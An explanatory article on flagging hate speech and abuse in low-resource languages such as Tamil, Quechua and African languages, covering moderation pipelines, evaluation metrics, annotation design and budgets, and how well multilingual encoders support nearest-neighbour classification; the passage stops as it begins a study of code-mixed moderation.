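# Flagging harmful content in low-resource languages, and the limits of nearest-neighbour classifiers

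## What flagging is and why some languages are poorly served

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps, hides or deletes, under its own rules and the law. Flagging is the step of marking a post as probably breaking a rule, so that a person or a system can act on it. Large platforms do most of their flagging of hate speech, threats and abuse with software that learns from examples people have labelled. English has many such examples, but most languages have almost none. These are low-resource languages, which have little digital text, few labelled datasets or weak language tools, however many people speak them. Erdocia and Walsh (2026) put roughly 90% of the world's 7,000 or more living languages in this group, and count only around one hundred with a meaningful presence in AI training data.

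### From publication to appeal

A post in Tamil, typed in Latin letters as much online Tamil is, might tell readers to drive the families of one caste out of a street. Soon after publication, a classifier gives the post a score, an estimate of how likely it is to break a given rule. At Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model makes this prediction and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. That decision usually depends on a threshold, the score above which the platform flags a post.

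If the Tamil post scores too low, it stays up unless somebody reports it. Even then, a person may not review it, because Meta lets its software resolve user reports wherever it can analyse the content. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. About 67% had reported a post, and Tamil speakers were the most likely to say the platform had ignored them.

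A post that does go to review joins a queue. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. The reviewer marks which policy the post breaks, and those marks become training data for the classifier, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains. If a language has no reviewers, nobody judges the hard cases and the classifier gets no new labels in that language.

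Users can appeal when a platform removes their content. The European Union's Digital Services Act also gives them access to independent dispute bodies. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People bring the cases they think they can win, so this figure doesn't show how often platforms err overall.

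Software is taking over more of the moderation process. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, where earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on the vendors who supply its human moderators. Meta lists gains on scams, adult solicitation and impersonation but doesn't break them down by language, so the announcement doesn't show how well the systems moderate each language they cover.

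### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 100 posts in the target language, the language in which posts must be flagged. Of these posts, 10 are harmful, a far higher share than on a real platform. The classifier flags 12 of the 100.

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55, and it is low if either is low. The same calculation for the legitimate posts, with "not flagged" as the correct answer, gives 0.94. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.74, so the ten harmful posts count as much as the ninety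 legitimate ones.

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all posts it gets right, is 90 out of 100. A classifier that never flags anything would have the same accuracy, and its macro F1 would be 0.47.

Platforms can report high accuracy even when their software misses much of the content it should catch. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what eight platforms declared under the Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. Facebook declared an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. This recall means the software misses nearly half of what it should catch, and the accuracy can round to 1.00 only if at most about one post in a hundred breaks a rule. YouTube declared an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015 for user content.

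The law also requires these figures for each official language of the Union. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Tamil, Quechua and Swahili are not official languages of the Union, so the law does not require figures for them.

Everything in the table depends on the threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier flag more posts, so recall rises or stays the same and precision usually falls. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. For example, ten harmful and ninety legitimate posts make 900 pairs, and if the harmful post scores higher in 720 of them, AUC is 0.80. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

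### What makes a language low-resource

Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, found definitions based on political and economic conditions, people and devices, data and tools, and how much say a community has in what others build for it. The most common criterion was a shortage of labelled data.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to whether it is low-resource. Elswah and colleagues studied four low-resource languages: Quechua, with about 10 million speakers; Tamil and Swahili, with about 80 million each; and the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb, with about 100 million. Finnish has 5 million, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) uses it as an example of a language that is not low-resource just because it has few speakers.

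Quechua lacks nearly everything needed to flag harmful content. It is a group of Andean language varieties, some very different from one another, and it is mostly spoken rather than written. It has few fixed spelling rules, so one word appears in several written forms, which leaves fewer examples of each form in the text that exists. One company representative told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Another large platform hired its first moderators who speak indigenous languages only a few years ago. Former moderators described policies that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and said that harmful posts stayed up because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent. Some users deliberately posted in Quechua what they expected the platform to remove in Spanish.

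Tamil is poorly served even though it has a large written literature and the government of Tamil Nadu has paid for work to digitise the language. Much of the available text comes from official documents and classical works, while people online write the spoken language, often in Latin letters and mixed with English. A count of Tamil words on the web therefore overstates how much a classifier can learn about Tamil insults.

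Moderators are also a resource, and companies do not allocate them according to need. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator numbers with the volume of posts in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic together averaged 55% of the English allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X, although Spanish has plenty of text. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists who build moderation tools for the same four languages that Elswah and colleagues studied, and likewise heard about social and political causes as well as scarce data. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, cites work on African languages identifying scarce data, ahead of model size, as the main bottleneck. These explanations are compatible, because labelling data takes money and companies have mostly spent it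 on other languages.

### Harmful posts left up, legitimate posts removed

A classifier can miss harmful posts, as it did with four in the table, which leads to under-enforcement. It can also flag legitimate posts, as in the six false alarms, which leads to over-enforcement if the platform acts on them. In the survey by Elswah and colleagues, 58% of Tamil respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 22% of Swahili respondents. Yet Tamil users said that well-known caste slurs stayed up after being reported. One interviewee repeatedly reported harassing posts without result, then published screenshots of the abuse, which the platform took down. These are users' own accounts, and some of the removals were surely correct, so the percentages are not error rates.

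A community can get both many false alarms and many misses when a classifier is poor at ranking harmful content above harmless content. For a single classifier in a single language, a stricter threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and it doesn't improve the ranking.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured this with test cases that native speakers wrote or validated in eleven languages. Some cases were harmless but looked like hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The figures below are for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe).

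| Test language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 0.54 |

The classifier makes both kinds of error more often in Arabic than in English. With an AUC of 0.59, no threshold will fix this, since moving the threshold mostly swaps misses for wrongful flags. The Hindi results are easier to misread. An auditor who checked only wrongful flags, and not misses, would conclude that Hindi speakers get the best service of the three groups.

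The test cases are deliberately hard, and the model was built to judge requests to chatbots, so platforms should not expect these exact rates. The comparison between languages is still informative. Sabadin and colleagues offer a plausible cause, which is that the systems rely more on the words in a message than on what the message does. A classifier trained on little text in a language has few other clues to use. The simplest system they tested, a list of offensive words, detected implicit hate mostly through names of groups, such as "gay" and "black", and those same words caused its false alarms.

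Human review corrects only some of this. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an audit of Twitter, estimated that existing staff could see between about 1% (Spanish) and 25% (German) of hateful posts. Failures in moderation can have grave consequences. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025) recounts how Facebook posts contributed to violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar in 2017.

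### Judging a post by its neighbours

A platform that has no Tamil labels can pay for some or try to use its English ones. Using the English labels requires a way to compare texts across languages, such as an encoder, which is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding typically has several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. Developers train multilingual encoders on text in many languages, sometimes on pairs of translations, aiming to give a Tamil sentence and its English translation nearly the same embedding. How well that works depends on how much Tamil text was in the training data.

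The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings. Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of hundreds, and one post were at (3, 4). A post at (4, 3) would have a similarity to it of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, nearly the maximum of 1. A post at (4, −3) would have a similarity to it of (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, which means the two embeddings point in unrelated directions.

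Developers can fine-tune an encoder, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for a particular task. For example, they can fine-tune a multilingual encoder on English hate-speech labels and then run it on Tamil posts. This is called transfer, which means using labels from a source language, usually English, to classify posts in a target language. If the developers use no Tamil labels, the transfer is zero-shot.

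The alternative is for the platform to store labelled English posts and their embeddings in an index. When a Tamil post arrives, the system computes its embedding, finds the k closest posts in the index, and gives the Tamil post the label that most of them have. This is k-nearest-neighbour classification, or kNN. In 2022, Sarwar and colleagues extended it with kNN+, a framework that trains a model to judge how a post relates to its neighbours. A reviewer can look up the posts behind a decision, and a new example takes effect as soon as somebody adds it to the index.

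Platforms already use a modest version of this principle. Meta's software acts on new posts that match, or nearly match, ones it has already found in violation. The page describing this also shows a limit of relying on similarity, using two almost identical images of a news headline in which changing two small words makes a false headline accurate.

The idea to be tested is that a classifier can judge a post in the target language by the labels of similar posts in a source language. An English index may contain nothing about caste, but it may well contain posts labelled "hateful" that tell readers to drive families of some race or religion out of a street. If the encoder places the Tamil post among those, the classifier labels it correctly. If it places the post among complaints about noisy neighbours, the threat stays up. The encoder may also place a Tamil news report that quotes the threat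 among the hateful posts, and the platform then removes the report. Even a faultless encoder cannot help if the people who labelled the English posts followed rules that omit caste, as the American policies that Tamil users complained about did.

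## Defining the label and collecting the first examples

A platform that wants to flag harmful Tamil posts needs some labelled Tamil examples, even if only to test whether its English examples work for Tamil. Before anyone labels a post, the platform has to turn its policy into questions that native speakers can answer quickly and consistently.

### Turning a policy into questions

Annotators (the people who label examples) answer broad questions inconsistently. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) first asked annotators only whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Agreement was 0.175, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers then asked whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. They counted a comment as hostile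 only if both answers were yes. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale, and most of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as negative.

A platform could label Tamil posts by asking three questions. Does the writer attack anyone, or only report or condemn what somebody else wrote? Does the attack concern the target's membership of a group? Does the policy list that group as protected? These invented posts show the resulting labels.

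| Post | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Drive the families of that caste out of our street" | Hate | Attacks people for belonging to a protected group |
| "I know where you live and I'm coming" | Abuse (threat) | Attacks one person, for no group-related reason |
| "You are an idiot" | Abuse (insult) | Demeans one person, for no group-related reason |
| "That was a damn good match" | Profanity | Swears without attacking anyone |
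| "He told us to drive those families out. Shame on him." | Neutral | Quotes hate in order to condemn it |

Annotators also need a rule for slurs that a group has reclaimed. Sabadin and colleagues reprint pairs from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, in which "queer" appears once as an attack and once in "We fought hard for queer rights." Four classifiers tested in 2021 got about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed cases right. If annotators also label by vocabulary, a classifier trained on their labels will learn the same mistake.

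The list of protected groups matters as much as the wording. Many English datasets follow a Western legal consensus built on characteristics such as race, religion and gender identity. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, also counts politics as a target of hate. In Tigrinya, annotators marked politics as the target of 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful tweets. A dataset built on the Western list would label many of these tweets as ordinary insults, just as one without caste would mislabel the Tamil threat.

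Even with good rules, annotators will disagree most about whether a text is hateful or only insulting. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain, a widely used English dataset, was over this distinction.

### Merging label sets

To use English examples to classify Tamil posts, a platform needs the same set of labels for both. The simplest set has two labels, flagged and neutral. *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* (2021), the preprint that introduced kNN+, applies these to 159,571 English comments from Wikipedia. A comment counts as flagged if it has any of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult or identity hate. By this definition, 10.2% of the comments are flagged.

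Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) used a narrower definition. To test a hate-speech classifier on GermEval, a set of German tweets labelled abuse, insult, profanity or other, they counted "abuse" as hate and everything else, including insults, as not hate. This makes 22% of the 3,532 test tweets positive, compared with 34% under the any-offence rule. Similar label names can also have different meanings. "Abuse" in GermEval means an attack on a group, while "abusive" in AfriHate covers offensive tweets that are not hate, so merging the two by name mixes hate with personal insults.

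After merging, a death threat and a swear word carry the same label, so a platform that wants to delete one and ignore the other can't tell them apart. Merging also hides contradictions between datasets. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that one dataset labels a sentence telling Mexicans to stay in their own countries as hate, while another labels "We don't want any Russians here!" as not hate. If both sentences go into one index, a similar Tamil post may have two close neighbours with opposite labels. The sensible precaution is to store each post's original label and dataset name in the index, and to merge labels only when computing a result.

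### Finding posts to label

Hateful posts are so rare that the way a team looks for them affects what it finds. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of collecting tweets from Nigerian Twitter. The first was to search for tweets containing words from a list of slurs and group names. The second was active learning, in which a model helps to choose what people label next. They trained a model on the keyword sample, ran it on 100 million tweets and had annotators label 100 of those it scored highest. They then retrained the model and repeated the process 25 times. The third was to draw tweets at random.

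| | Keywords | Active learning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a final label | 1,607 | 2,405 | 29,999 |
| Share that is hateful | about 33% | 25% | 0.16% |
| Hateful tweets containing no listed keyword | 7.5% | 72.5% | 93.8% |

The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so its last figure is approximate, but the gap is very large. Nearly all the hateful tweets on Nigerian Twitter used none of the listed words, so a keyword search would almost certainly miss them. Keywords also bring in harmless posts. Muhammad and colleagues searched for *aboki*, which is an insult in southern Nigeria but means "friend" in the north, and most of their first Hausa tweets were neutral.

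Active learning found more varied hate, and models trained on it did better on the random tweets than models trained on equally many keyword tweets. But annotators never see the kinds of hate that the model selecting the examples scores low. Active learning also doesn't always help. Hakimi and colleagues tried four versions and none reliably beat random selection, though a language model had already narrowed their pool to comments about immigration. Active learning is probably worth the effort when harmful posts are rare in the pool. Developers can also search existing datasets for examples that resemble the target posts.

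User reports come from people who understand the language, but they over-represent groups that organise. CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content* (2024) describes users who report harassing posts en masse because single reports achieve nothing. A hostile group could do the same to a legitimate post. The reporting tool can also exclude people. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) analysed reports that a campaign group had gathered through an English form, and almost all the data was about English.

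All of these methods require access to posts. Specialists told Shahid and colleagues that companies' restrictions on access to public posts had made it much harder to build tools for local languages. Researchers have relied heavily on Twitter. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) found that most English, Arabic and Spanish hate-speech data comes from a handful of countries.

### Translated examples and native ones

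Translating an English dataset avoids the search. The kNN+ experiments used a set of 600 English comments translated into each of five languages. The researchers acknowledged that this set might not be ideal, because what counts as abuse depends on culture.

Translated comments keep the targets and topics of the originals, so a Tamil version of American comments will contain few caste insults, however good the translator. Translated text is also tidier than what people write themselves. Translating American comments would not produce a tweet like the one in AfriHate that begins in English, switches to Twi after two words and calls a Ghanaian party's Ewe members animals.

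Translated posts are more useful for checking that annotators in different languages apply the same standard. For *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), separate groups labelled English, Urdu and Spanish tweets. Experts translated 510 tweets into English for every group to label. Comparing labels on the same tweets shows whether the groups differ in their judgement or only in the posts they received. The annotators also met to discuss insults such as the Urdu word for "dog".

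### AfriHate

Muhammad and colleagues ran the largest test of the native-speaker approach in African languages. They collected tweets from 2012 to 2023, before Twitter ended free academic access. Native speakers supplied keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers for more through an anonymous form. Where harmful tweets were still scarce, annotators first picked out likely ones from a larger pool.

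The usual crowdsourcing sites have too few speakers of these languages, so the team recruited and trained its own annotators, with a native speaker in charge of quality for each language. Three or four people labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral, and the team used the majority label. The table gives the annotators' agreement (0 again means chance level) and the F1 scores of AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder that the team fine-tuned on all 15 languages together. The last column gives the scores of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, when prompted with 20 examples.

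| Language | Agreement | Macro F1, encoder | F1 on hate, encoder | F1 on hate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Igbo | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Zulu | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Xhosa | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Amharic | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
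| Tigrinya | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Oromo | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Twi | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Somali | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Yorùbá | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Some of the highest agreement figures come from languages where people had already picked out the likely cases, which made the labelling easier. The figures therefore don't show in which languages hate is clearest.

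A merged label can hide a model's failure on one of the categories it combines. On Yorùbá tweets, the encoder scored above 0.80 for both the abusive and neutral classes but failed almost entirely on hate, for which the whole dataset held only 150 examples. If hate and abuse had been merged into "flagged", the score might have looked respectable. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models built on this data to remove content automatically.

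### How many labels a language needs

Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) wrote the standard reference on this question, *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*. They fine-tuned models on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, drawing ten samples at each of 12 sizes. Some of the models were first trained on 20,000 English examples. These are the macro F1 scores of one multilingual encoder, with and without the English training.

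| Test language | English first | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | No | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | Yes | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Arabic | No | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | No | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Hindi | Yes | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

English data helps most when there are few local labels, and by 2,000 it makes little difference. A simple equation fits the curves well, with N as the number of target-language labels:

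macro F1 = β₀ + β₁ × ln N

Under this equation, each doubling of N adds the same amount, β₁ × ln 2. For Spanish after English, β₁ is 0.0363, so a doubling adds about 0.025. That gain requires 100 more labels when starting from 100, and 1,000 more when starting from 1,000.

These scores come from test posts collected in the same way as the training posts. On separately written test cases, the Arabic model first fine-tuned on English scored 0.60 with 20 labels but only 0.31 with 2,000. Röttger and colleagues attribute the drop to narrow training data, since the Arabic tweets were collected using keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. They recommend collecting target-language posts in several different ways, labelling a small batch and measuring the gain before labelling more. They also recommend starting from a multilingual model fine-tuned on English and never relying on a single test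 set.

Later work supports the shape of the curve but not one universal number of labels. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained simple models without pretraining on African-language texts. About 400 labels were enough to reach 90% of the full-data score when sorting news by topic. For the sentiment of tweets, which is closer to hate speech, scores were still rising at the full training size in 11 of 12 languages, and the team advises planning for thousands of labels. Adding data from other languages raised macro F1 by an average of 0.08 with 25 labelled tweets, but gave no gain with 800. The encoder in Röttger's experiments had already been pretrained on a great deal of Spanish and Hindi. A Quechua project lacks that advantage, so the number of labels it needs may be closer to the tweet figures.

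Machine labels can be much cheaper than human labels. Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label the whole pool of almost 26,000 comments. Three of the four encoders they tested learned more from the machine labels, but those encoders were also more confident when they were wrong. The comments were in German, so the results may not carry over to a low-resource language. A team working in such a language would still need human labels to check the machine ones.

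### When annotators disagree

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts. Five people per country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of posts. Australian and British labels matched on 83.7%, and Singaporean and South African labels on 74.0%. The Australian and British majorities labelled a post complaining that Malays act "holier than thou" as hate, but the Singaporean majority did not.

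Individuals differ too, so the researchers compared these figures with the agreement between randomly mixed groups of annotators. National groups agreed with each other clearly less than the random groups did. So nationality matters, but it is a crude guide to how a person will judge content. In *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), Singaporeans agreed with one another less often than they agreed with Americans.

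A panel of Tamil speakers drawn from one caste might overlook insults that another caste would recognise at once, so hiring native speakers isn't enough. Sabadin and colleagues describe similar American research, in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Tonneau and colleagues hired one annotator from each of Nigeria's four largest ethnic groups. A team should also keep every annotator's vote, because a two-to-one split may reflect a disagreement between communities.

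### A labelling budget

Suppose a team hires six Tamil annotators from different castes and regions at $12 an hour, the rate Tonneau and colleagues paid in Nigeria. Each makes 120 judgements an hour, well below the 200 in Hakimi's pilot, so one judgement costs $0.10. The other quantities are illustrative.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training and meetings, 4 hours per annotator | 24 | $288 |
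| Pilot of the questions: 100 posts, 6 judgements each | 5 | $60 |
| First training batch: 400 posts, 3 judgements each | 10 | $120 |
| Second training batch: 400 posts, 3 judgements each | 10 | $120 |
| Test set: 600 posts, 3 judgements each | 15 | $180 |
| Language lead who checks quality, at $18 an hour | 20 | $360 |
| Paid debriefing, 1 hour per annotator | 6 | $72 |
| Total | 90 | $1,200 |

The budget is enough only if the team searches for posts that are likely to be hateful. At the Nigerian rate of 0.16%, finding 100 hateful posts by random sampling would take about 62,500 posts and cost $18,750 in judgements, which is why a test set with a realistic share of harmful posts is expensive. With a keyword search that is right a third of the time, the team would need to judge only 300 posts, for $90.

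That saving also exposes annotators to more hateful posts per hour. Each annotator here makes 800 judgements. If a third of the posts are hateful, each annotator will read about 270 hateful posts, some aimed at their own community. A limit of two hours a day keeps the daily load to 240 posts, compared with the 700 to 1,000 items that commercial moderators described. Hakimi and colleagues told annotators what they would see before they accepted the work, let them pause or withdraw without penalty, and paid them the same however fast they worked.

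The team should train a model on the first batch before it commissions the second. In the five languages Röttger studied, doubling the number of labelled examples after first training on English raised macro F1 by between 0.01 and 0.03. If macro F1 rises at a similar rate across the first 400 posts, the team can decide whether that gain is worth $120 and another 200 judgements from each annotator.

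## Checking that the embedding model can read the language

A team with a few hundred labelled Tamil posts should check the encoder before building an English index. If the encoder places Tamil posts at random among the English ones, their nearest neighbours will be random too, and no voting rule can fix that. The check needs only a few hundred posts with translations, and no training.

### How an encoder learns to match translations

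kNN+ finds its neighbours with LaBSE, an encoder for 109 languages. Its developers at Google, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, trained it in two stages. First the model learned to fill in hidden words, using 17 billion ordinary sentences and also pairs of translations set side by side. Then it learned to match translations, using 6 billion pairs that the team had collected from web pages. The team capped each language at 100 million pairs, and many languages had far fewer.

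In the second stage, the model receives a batch of 4,096 pairs and turns every sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers. Training then raises the similarity between each sentence and its own translation and lowers its similarity to the other 4,095 translations in the batch. For a sentence x with translation y, *LEALLA* (2023) writes the quantity that training minimises as:

loss(x, y) = −log [ e^(s(x, y) − m) / ( e^(s(x, y) − m) + Σ e^(s(x, yₙ)) ) ]

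Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over the other translations yₙ in the batch, and m is a margin subtracted from the correct translation's score. Suppose a batch has only three pairs, and a Tamil sentence scores 5 with its own translation and 3 and 2 with the others. Without a margin, the fraction is 148 / (148 + 20 + 7) = 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. With LaBSE's margin of 0.3, the correct score drops to 4.7, the fraction drops to 0.80, and the loss rises to 0.22, so training pulls the pair together harder. In one version of the model, the margin raised the share of United Nations sentences matched to the right translation from 67% to 87%.

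On Tatoeba, a collection of up to 1,000 sentences per language with English translations, LaBSE found the right translation 95% of the time in 36 commonly tested languages and 83.7% across all 112. It averaged 60.5% in the thirty or so languages that had no known training data. Feng and colleagues suspect that the higher-scoring languages in this group benefit from training data in a closely related language, as Faroese does from Icelandic.

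An English index will almost never contain a translation of the Tamil post, so the encoder has to find posts that are merely similar. LaBSE is relatively weak at this. On an English test of graded similarity, its scores had a correlation of 0.728 with human judgements, against 0.825 for an earlier encoder that covers only 16 languages. Feng and colleagues think that training on translations makes the model good at recognising equivalent sentences but worse at judging partial overlap.

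### Encoders that cover more languages

OmniSONAR, which Meta trained on more than 4,200 language varieties, now has the widest coverage. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) first built an encoder for 200 languages and froze it as a "teacher". They then trained a second model, the "student", so that its embedding of a sentence in a new language matched the teacher's embedding of the translation. The table shows how often each encoder picked the wrong English sentence as the translation.

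| Encoder | FLORES (201 languages) | BOUQuET (177) | AfroLingu-MT (38 African) | Bible (1,560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 10.2% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 80.3% |
| mE5-large | 7.5% | 31.8% | 29.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 27.0% | 54.8% | 65.5% | 85.4% |
| SONAR, Meta's earlier encoder | 1.4% | 32.2% | 33.4% | 68.7% |
| OmniSONAR | 0.7% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 3.9% |

The results in the Bible column are the most impressive, but they are the least useful to a platform because OmniSONAR's training data includes Bible translations, which are among the few texts available in many of these languages. The African column is a safer guide, and even the best encoder there is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

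A model pretrained on many languages may still be poor at matching sentences across them. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) describes a model pretrained on text in over 1,800 languages. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) reports that this model scored only 1.8 out of 100 at matching FLORES translations in nine African languages. It was pretrained to fill in hidden words, without LaBSE's second stage. Developers can fine-tune such a model into a good classifier, but they shouldn't use it unchanged to search an index.

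Checking whether the target language is on the list of pretraining languages is still worthwhile. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) reports 816 transfer experiments on 12 African languages. F1 was 25% to 27% higher when the target language was in the model's pretraining data.

### Fragments, scripts and spellings

Before an encoder processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from letter sequences common in the training text. Common English words therefore stay whole, while words in a rare language break into fragments that mean little by themselves. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which tested language models on names, found that names averaged 16.5 tokens in their native script and 5.7 in their usual Latin spelling.

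Token counts are easy to collect but predict failure poorly. In the same experiments, the correlation between how badly a name fragmented and how much the Latin spelling helped was only 0.12 to 0.15. When Janeiro and colleagues shrank OmniSONAR's vocabulary from 256,000 tokens to 8,000, the average Bible sentence grew from 50 tokens to 73, but the retrieval error stayed just under 5%. They also modelled what made 1,420 new languages easy or hard to match with English. The amount of training text in the language was the best predictor, ahead of fragmentation and the amount of text in related languages.

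A script missing from the vocabulary does more damage, because the tokeniser replaces text it cannot represent with an unknown-text marker and the content is lost. With the vocabulary of mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, this happened to 71% of Sinhala tokens. Feng and colleagues gave LaBSE a vocabulary four times as large as mBERT's.

Romanised text, which people type in Latin letters instead of the native script, causes a failure that is harder to notice. The vocabulary contains all the letters, so no unknown markers appear, but the encoder may never have learned what the words mean in that spelling. Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney (2025), in *Lost in Transliteration*, used a program to romanise Russian and Chinese search queries, then searched native-script documents with BGE-M3, a popular multilingual encoder. They scored each query 1 if the right document came first, 1/2 if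 it came second and so on, and 0 if it fell outside the top ten.

| Queries | Native script | Romanised | Romanised, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.244 | 0.124 | 0.263 |
| Chinese | 0.234 | 0.008 | 0.138 |

For the last column, Chari and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on an equal mix of native and romanised queries. This nearly closed the gap in Russian, but it made native-script search worse in both languages on a separate collection of news articles. Real Tamil posts may be harder still, because people don't spell words as consistently as a program does.

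The trouble comes from training a model on one spelling and using it on another, not from Latin letters themselves. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) describes encoders pretrained only on romanised text. Their average scores were within 1.3% of those of native-script encoders, and there was no real difference for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese.

How well an embedding model reads a dialect depends heavily on whether it was trained on related languages. When Janeiro and colleagues trained only on better-resourced languages, the error on the least-resourced group, which the model had not seen, fell from about 60% to 40%. When the unseen languages came from families absent from the training data, the error fell by only 2 to 5 points. Training on standard Arabic can therefore help a model read Maghrebi Arabic, although local insults may be exactly the words that differ. Training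 on Spanish will help much less with Quechua, which is unrelated.

### One statement in three forms

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) measured how code-mixing (combining languages in one post) affects moderation. The researchers started with English statements about 34 identity groups. Each statement had a human label of hate or not hate. A program rewrote each one in a Tamil-English mix and in Tamil. The researchers inspected 500 rewritten pairs by hand and filtered out about a quarter of the candidates, leaving 3,017 test statements in all three forms.

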